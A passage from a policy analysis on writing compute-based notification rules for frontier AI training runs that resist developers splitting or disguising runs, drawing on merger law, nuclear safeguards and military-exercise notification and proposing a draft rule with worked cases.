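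The clause may not cover "reverse acquihires", a newer kind of deal that is popular in the AI industry. In these deals, a large company hires a start-up's best staff and licenses its technology without buying the company (Mintz, 2026). The duty to notify covers only purchases of voting shares or assets, the American Action Forum notes, so the parties generally do not file. The FTC's top antitrust official thinks these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that his staff are getting better at finding the deals early, but that completed ones can be difficult to unwind.

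Officials have to apply the law to the substance of a deal even if they prove that the parties wanted to avoid notice. If the deal is in substance a set of job offers and a licence, the law may not cover it, though the FTC could argue that some licences are assets. An anti-avoidance clause for AI training would have the same limit. Officials could use it to treat three runs as one if a developer had separated them only on paper, but not to count a teacher model's compute if the law excludes it.

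### The effect of the waiting period

Uncertainty about when a plan exists causes much less trouble in merger law than in AI law, because the parties cannot complete a merger until the waiting period ends. If they file a week late, they usually finish a week late. The EU's AI Act has no waiting period, so a developer loses nothing by deciding late that a run is "planned".

The merger rules do more to prevent notices that come too early. In an ordinary deal, the parties must swear that they have signed a contract, an agreement in principle or a letter of intent, and that they intend in good faith to complete the purchase. A company that buys shares from the public has no such agreement with the target, so it must state how much it intends to buy. Officials reject a notice that states only that the buyer "may acquire" all the shares, depending on the market. A notice also expires if the buyer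 has not gone ahead within a year after the waiting period. These rules address one of AI developers' worries about early notice, because they keep speculative and outdated plans out of officials' files.

A training decision is harder to date than a merger because it usually has no counterparty. A merger's buyer and seller have opposing interests and want a signed document, whereas a developer with its own chips can decide in a meeting. A waiting period could also cost a developer more than the filing itself. If 10,000 H100s cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days would cost $14.4 million. A developer that filed a month ahead would avoid this cost, unless a late change to its plan required a new notice.

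American merger officials have also had trouble requiring more information from companies. In February 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down a longer notification form that had taken effect a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Mondaq reports that the FTC had estimated that complying would cost three times as much as under the old form, and that the court found no proof that the benefits reasonably outweighed that cost. An American agency that demanded long AI notices without clear authority from Congress could face a similar challenge.

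### What officials must prove about intent

The cash and merger rules use different tests of intent. The table applies them to a developer that splits a training effort of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into three runs, under a law that requires notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP. The last row shows a law that adds up all the compute behind a model.

| Test | The developer was waiting for chips | It wanted to avoid notice and thought splitting was legal | It wanted to avoid notice and knew splitting was illegal |
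|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that splitting is illegal (*Ratzlaf*) | No offence | No offence | Offence |
| Purpose of avoiding a report (cash law since 1994) | No offence | Offence | Offence |
| Purpose of avoiding notice (merger clause) | Three runs, no notice | One run, notice due | One run, notice due |
| No test of intent (cumulative compute) | Notice due | Notice due | Notice due |

Only the last test lets officials avoid arguing about a developer's motives. It also requires notice from developers that paused for innocent reasons, but filling out a short form does them little harm, and officials want to know about their models anyway.

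A test of purpose works best when the parties have left a clear record. Canon and Toshiba had admitted that an ordinary purchase "simply was not possible" before the deadline, and the $900 sale of a $6.1 billion company had no obvious business reason. But a developer can usually give a technical reason for stopping and restarting a training run, and it may have had both that reason and a wish to avoid notification.

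The dispute in *Ratzlaf* would matter less for a duty that the developer itself owes. Blackmun pointed out that the bank owed the report, so a customer could know about the duty without knowing that splitting was a crime. A developer that stays silent when it knows it must give notice also knows that its silence is illegal.

### Nuclear plants and the date of the decision

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants and must send it design information about new ones. Code 3.1, a provision in a technical supplement to each country's agreement with the IAEA, sets the deadline. The 1976 version normally required the information at least 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material, so a country could spend years building a plant before it had to tell the inspectors.

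After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's board changed the standard wording in 1992. The new version, known as modified Code 3.1, requires a country to provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises its construction.

Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, six months after an opposition group revealed the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran announced it was returning to the 1976 version. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone.

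In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it. Iran argued that it had given notice early, since the plant was more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material. It said it had decided to build at Fordow in the second half of 2007, after returning to the old wording of the notification rule that March. But the IAEA's November 2009 report described satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. If Iran decided to build the plant before March 2007, it should have given notice then, even on its own view of the law.

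The IAEA concluded that Iran had broken the arrangement whichever date was right. Earlier that year, however, its legal adviser had told the board that it was hard to call the use of the old deadline a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified version. Iran agreed to do so under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped again in February 2021.

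The 1976 deadline had the same weakness as a duty that begins with the first training step, because the country owed notice only after it had committed its money. The modified version gives much earlier warning, but its deadline depends on a decision inside a government rather than on the arrival of nuclear material, which inspectors can observe. In Iran's case, construction work gave the IAEA evidence of when the government had decided. A developer that trains in an existing data centre may leave outsiders no comparable evidence.

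This kind of legal dispute would be less likely with a company. Iran could claim that it had never fully accepted the new wording, and the IAEA could not fine Iran. A developer cannot choose to follow an older version of a law, though it can challenge the current one in court.

### Military exercises and the single command

The Vienna Document is an agreement on military openness among the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia and the United States. Its 2011 version requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, or with certain numbers of tanks or other heavy weapons. If the exercise has at least 13,000 troops, the host must also invite foreign observers. Troops count toward the same total if they take part in the same exercise under "a single operational command".

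Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in September 2017, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. Germany's defence minister put the real number at more than 100,000, though some later Western estimates were considerably lower. Western governments accused Russia of running several connected exercises at the same time and declaring them separately, which Russia denied. An exact count of soldiers would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which drills belonged to Zapad.

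The Vienna Document also has an exception for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops. Governments have to give notice of such an exercise only when it begins. In February 2014, Russia announced a surprise exercise with 150,000 troops while its forces were taking over Crimea. A similar exception for unplanned training runs would give developers a reason to put off deciding on a run until the last minute.

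The document is a political commitment, so no court can rule on whether several exercises are really one. A country can ask another for an explanation of unusual military activity, due within 48 hours, and can request an inspection, but no country has to accept more than three inspections a year. Western governments proposed lower thresholds and tighter rules for surprise exercises, but changes need every member's agreement, and Russia refused. In February 2022 Russia and Belarus maintained that another joint exercise was below the thresholds, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. Days after the exercise was due to end, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

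This is the closest of the four parallels to splitting a training effort, because "a single operational command" leaves the same kind of loophole as "a training run". The computation behind a model is harder to define and count than soldiers are, but it is easier to show that two training stages are connected than that two exercises are, because the developer's files normally record whether the second stage started from the first one's weights. A regulator with legal powers can demand those files, whereas the Vienna Document gives governments no right to see Russia's military orders.

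## How could a notification rule be written to resist avoidance?

A rule resists avoidance best if it counts all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it, and ties the deadline to an event that leaves a record. Most of the necessary wording already exists in the European guidelines, American state laws or merger law, but no AI law combines it. The draft rule below uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers crossing it would only have to file a short notice, and the expensive testing and security duties would begin at a higher threshold.

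### What counts, and whose work

> A model's training compute is all the computation that produced its weights. It includes every earlier run whose weights the model inherits, every model merged into it, and the generation and grading of training data by the developer or on its behalf.

This clause counts the compute used to train a model and any earlier models it was built from, so a developer can't lower the total by dividing the work into runs, calling a later stage fine-tuning or enlarging an old model. The European Commission and California already include later stages in the total, and the Commission also counts merged models. The clause excludes experiments that only inform researchers and the training of a teacher model, which would need its own notice if it crossed the threshold.

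Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list harder cases for a definition of training compute. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, the draft excludes the lost work because it did not produce the final weights. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, the draft counts the operations that adjust the weights but not those that answer the users. If an AI system discovers a design that makes a small model very capable, the draft excludes the computation behind the discovery, just as it excludes experiments by people.

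Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they object that each has several and that states may choose different ones, so the same model could fall under the law in one state and not in another. A regulator would have to publish worked examples and revise them as training methods change.

> Anyone who plans to take a model past the threshold must give notice, however little computation they add. Work by affiliates, contractors and partners in a common plan counts as the developer's own. If several companies owe notice, one filing is enough, but each is liable until one files.

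The first sentence closes the gap in the European rules that leaves nobody obliged to notify when a second company takes a model over the threshold. Legislators could copy California's definition of affiliates and use New York's phrase about persons "acting in concert" to cover partners. Shared liability gives the members of a consortium a reason to agree early on who will file.

A company that builds on someone else's model needs to know how much compute went into it. The rule should therefore require developers to state the total whenever they publish or license a model's weights.

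### When the duty arises

> A developer must estimate the model's final training compute before the first run whose weights the developer expects to keep. It must give notice if the estimate plus 30% exceeds the threshold, and must repeat the estimate whenever its plans change.

The 30% is the margin of error that the European Commission accepts. If developers add it to their estimates, they have to file once the original estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so an honest underestimate no longer delays the notice until the middle of training. Some of these models will end up below the threshold, and their developers will have filed a short form unnecessarily.

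> A plan exists once the developer reserves or assigns enough chips, for long enough, that training could take the model past the threshold. The developer must then give notice within seven days and, for a new run, before training starts.

Erben and colleagues favour notice at about the time a developer reserves chips, although no law yet uses a reservation as its trigger. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal to make cloud companies check their largest customers, gives a practical reason for this timing. Advanced chips are scarce enough that a customer who needs thousands of them has to request them in advance.

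The same proposal also shows that a reservation can overstate how much compute a model will be trained with. A project's total chip use may be two to four times its training compute, because developers also run experiments. Chips that could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore produce a model trained with only 4 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer should be able to rebut the presumption with a record of what else the chips will be used for, if it made the record when it reserved them and not after an official asked.

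### Where the rule applies, and who else reports

> The rule applies if the chips are in the country, if the developer or a company that controls it is based there, or if the developer or an affiliate supplies any general-purpose model there.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal based the duty to notify on the developer's home country, and the EU's AI Act bases it on the market where the model is offered. If a rule applied when any one of these links or the location of the chips fell within its jurisdiction, a developer could not avoid it by renting chips abroad or forming a foreign subsidiary. The rule would also cover models that a company keeps to itself, because the duty would not depend on a plan to release them. However, a Californian company that sells in Europe would have to notify both the US and the EU, unless the two governments agreed on a common form.

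> A compute provider must report any customer that reserves enough chips to reach a fifth of the threshold within 100 days. A customer and its affiliates count as one customer. The part of a developer that runs its data centres counts as a compute provider.

This second report lets officials find a customer that should have filed a notice but did not. A fifth of the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 580 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. To use 10^25 FLOP without appearing in any report, a developer would need to split the work among at least six providers. But many companies rent 580 chips just to answer their users' questions, so officials should respond to a report by checking their list of notices and, at most, asking a question.

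President Biden's executive order envisaged reports from cloud providers about their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues think providers' records are good enough for such reports, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has tested provider reporting against companies that try to defeat it. It also finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

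### Two backstops

> If a main purpose of an arrangement is to avoid or delay notice, the regulator applies the rule to what the developer did in substance.

The wording of the anti-avoidance clause comes from merger law. The clause is needed in few cases because the other clauses do not depend on motive. It would cover a developer that repeatedly rents the same chips for a week at a time so that no single reservation is large enough to count. It could not expand the definition of training compute to include a teacher model's compute.

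> The regulator may name a developer whose recent models perform as well as models above the threshold. That developer must give notice of every new model above 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission can already designate a capable model below the threshold, but by then the model usually exists. If the Commission designated the developer instead, the developer would have to give notice of its next model before training it. California's legislature considered another approach in 2024, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The May version of SB 1047 also covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped this test, which would have kept efficient models covered as methods improved, and added a minimum cost of $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models.

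In the United States, Congress would have to explicitly grant a regulator the power to name developers. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that relied on an implied power could easily lose in court.

### Four tests

Each of these cases ends with a model above 10^25 FLOP:

- Three sister companies each carry out one stage of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.
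- A company downloads a checkpoint that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.7 × 10^24.
- A developer's foreign subsidiary trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on chips that it rents abroad from a foreign provider.
- A developer with its own chips uses 10^23 FLOP a day, approves ten days at a time and stops on day 110.

The table compares the draft with a narrow rule, which covers single planned runs on domestic chips and allows two weeks for filing.

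| Case | Narrow rule | Draft rule | How the draft could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage effort | No notice | Before stage one | If the companies really decide stage by stage, notice comes before stage two, after a third of the compute |
| Extended checkpoint | No notice | From the first company before its run, and from the second before it adds anything | The first company is beyond the rule's reach, and the second cannot find out how much compute it used |
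| Foreign rented cluster | No notice | Before training, because the parent controls the subsidiary | The foreign provider sends no report, so officials may not discover a breach |
| Run without a fixed end | As late as day 113, after training has ended | By about day 76 | The developer decides late, and officials have only a few weeks |

The first company in the checkpoint case must file because 9 × 10^24 FLOP plus 30% exceeds the threshold. In the last case, the developer must file when it approves days 71 to 80, which raises its forecast to 8 × 10^24. If it does so on day 69, the seven days end on day 76, 24 days before the model crosses 10^25 FLOP.

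A foreign company with no chips, owners or customers in the country has no duty to notify under the rule, however large its model. A small model trained on a large teacher's outputs can also stay below the threshold, because its compute total includes the generation of those outputs but not the teacher's own training. Running a finished model for longer on each question adds nothing to its total either. A company willing to break the law can still hide a training run on its own chips or with providers abroad. Koonin (2026) argues that this verification problem makes the global frontier of AI fundamentally harder to police than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

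### What a broad rule costs

Officials would receive more notices than they need. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median implies about 135 more models in under four years, or three a month. The forecast covers only released models, so unreleased models, cancelled runs and the 30% margin would add to the number of notices. Officials could read even ten short forms a month, but they could not test ten models a month, so a notice should not automatically lead to an evaluation.

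Legal uncertainty is a stronger objection. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an unclear definition leads cautious companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it by accident, while the public pays for the litigation. An anti-avoidance clause adds to the uncertainty because a company cannot be sure what purpose an official will infer from its training schedule. Merger lawyers already work with such a clause, but they have decades of practice to draw on.

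A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by giving any developer that asks a binding answer in advance, within two weeks, on whether it owes notice. The law could add a safe harbour for developers that follow the published examples. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the Washington nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, usefully proposes that developers face no penalties for filing errors they find and correct in good faith, and that nobody be punished for a truthful disclosure alone. Neither the safe harbour nor the blueprint's protection should cover a developer that never made an estimate.

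A central file of training plans could also leak. The blueprint would keep its filings confidential, store them under strict security and exempt trade secrets from public records requests. Foreign spies may still gain access to the filings, so the first notice should include only the developer's name, the expected compute and the start date.

A well-funded start-up can afford 10^25 FLOP, which cost roughly $10 million at the 2025 price, and the price keeps falling. The blueprint would exempt such companies by covering only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That test is a poor fit for an early notice because it would also exempt a new company with no past spending that has raised $2 billion and is about to start its first large run. A one-page notice at a low threshold, with no other duties attached, is a better way to spare small firms.

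Smaller AI labs may have more to fear from unpublished rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes complaints about an unpublished federal framework for releasing advanced models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

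Ball and Ramakrishnan have a deeper objection to thresholds. They predict that developers will keep models just below the threshold, regulators will respond by auditing how they train, and both sides will spend a great deal of effort without making anyone safer. That is a fair prediction for a threshold that triggers expensive duties. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid a one-page form, but they might well do so to stay below the higher threshold where testing begins. Under the draft, developers and regulators would still have this contest over the testing threshold, but officials would already know about the model.

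### Does training compute track danger?

Critics also doubt that training compute identifies the right models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both fields. These models also perform better when they reason for longer, which adds nothing to their training compute.

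Better algorithms further weaken the link between training compute and capability. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found a doubling time of about nine months for language models. The compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, in about 53 months at the first rate or 30 months at the second. A fixed threshold then misses capable new models while still covering inefficient old ones.

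Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* goes further and argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. It proposes basing rules on a system's use and training data. For example, a notice about large training runs would not help with a hospital's faulty diagnostic model.

These are convincing reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger. They are weaker reasons not to use it as the trigger for an early notice, from which officials only need to learn that an ambitious project is about to begin. The alternative measures are mostly unavailable at that stage, and the companies that make very capable small models tend to train large ones as well. The weak point is a newcomer with a much better algorithm, because officials would get no notice of its first model and could name the developer only after that model had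 surprised them.

### Rules that depend less on identifying a run

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can apply this test without deciding where one training run ends and another begins, and the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends selecting developers, because a system's abilities now depend on the model, the software around it and the compute used to run it.

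A spending test works against splitting only if it applies on its own, without a compute threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that most of SB 53's requirements also depend on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation combines a spending test with the same compute threshold.

Spending tests can also miss large training runs. In Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of three companies' research spending on compute. At those shares, a company that spends just under $1 billion on research compute could put $96 million to $226 million into final runs, enough for one or two models of 10^26 FLOP at 2025 prices. Officials also could not tell from a list of large companies when any of them will start training.

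Regular reports could fill that gap. The August blueprint would require confidential reports every quarter, and an extra one within four business days of a material change, modeled on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would cover how far AI systems have taken over the developer's own research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's results that people check. In October, the same group released a framework for disclosing AI's part in building new models, which DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Charnock and Mehta (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, likewise propose categories of information for private periodic reports on models that companies use internally.

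Such reports could reveal progress that a compute threshold would miss, since automated research may improve models without a larger training run. But officials could not tell from a figure for automated work that a run will begin next week. The August blueprint leaves each developer to specify in its safety framework when it will notify federal authorities. A legislature could require the quarterly report to also list every large model in training or planned for the next six months. The four-day update would also fix a delay in the Commerce Department's old schedule, which let a developer wait until July to report a plan made on 16 April.

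In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how they use all their compute, split into categories such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland wants this as a first step towards slowing development, and argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research if some of its compute is unmonitored.

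*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how such an audit could rule out a hidden run. The operator only has to account for enough chip time that the rest could not have held a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Its operator would have to account for about 92% of the year's operations to exclude a run of 10^26 FLOP, and more than 99% to exclude one of 10^25. Accounting for more than 99% is probably not achievable, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory and the count is never exact.

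In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on running the system of disclosure and checks it has chosen. The paper takes its name from an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs stronger capacity for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. It also warns that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years. A list of planned training would fit this system well, because it would give officials something to verify before an incident occurs.

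A threshold could also rise with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. That would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a developer planning a run may not know how large its rivals' secret runs are, so the regulator would have to publish a figure in advance. A moving threshold would also stop covering models of a given size even though they had become no safer. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, a new model of 5 × 10^26 would no longer need a notice.

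Updating a threshold can be slow. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. American agencies usually need months or years to change a rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government revised the figure repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

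Triggers based on a model's capabilities avoid this drift. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and Americans for Responsible Innovation hopes to adopt one eventually. Such a definition suits rules about release but cannot trigger a notice for a model that does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that this kind of definition would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

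However, a result from one model can trigger a duty for the next. The Institute for Progress proposes such conditional thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources towards safety work or new applications. The draft's power to name developers follows the same logic, but the consequence is much lighter.

### Time and power to act

Advance notice lets an official stop a dangerous training run only if the law also gives the official the power to intervene and enough time to use it before the run starts. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations told the US Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

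Merger law suggests how to provide the time:

> Nobody may take a model past the threshold until 14 days after giving notice.

This clause also removes the reward for deciding late. If the developer in the fourth test ignored its earlier deadline and filed on day 99, it would have to pause on day 100 and wait until day 113. The run needs about 2,900 H100s, so at $2 per chip-hour the pause would cost about $1.8 million. Filing two weeks earlier would avoid the pause. The developer can continue without approval after the waiting period, so the clause is not a licensing requirement.

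The August blueprint describes an emergency order that could halt development, internal use or release. Named senior officials could issue it with immediate effect, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force for a limited time while the court decided, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

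A notice filed before training can hardly provide such evidence because there is no model to test yet. Officials would have to use the waiting period to study the developer's previous model, ask about security and arrange to test checkpoints during the run. The blueprint also offers an easier route by requiring each developer's safety framework to state the conditions under which the developer will stop. Officials could then hold the developer to its own published rule without first proving an emergency.

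A power to intervene without a clear rule also has problems. According to the August blueprint, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Blocking a release also comes late, after the model has been trained. Barnett observes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few, and that it may be impossible to prove to other governments that a developer has deleted every copy.
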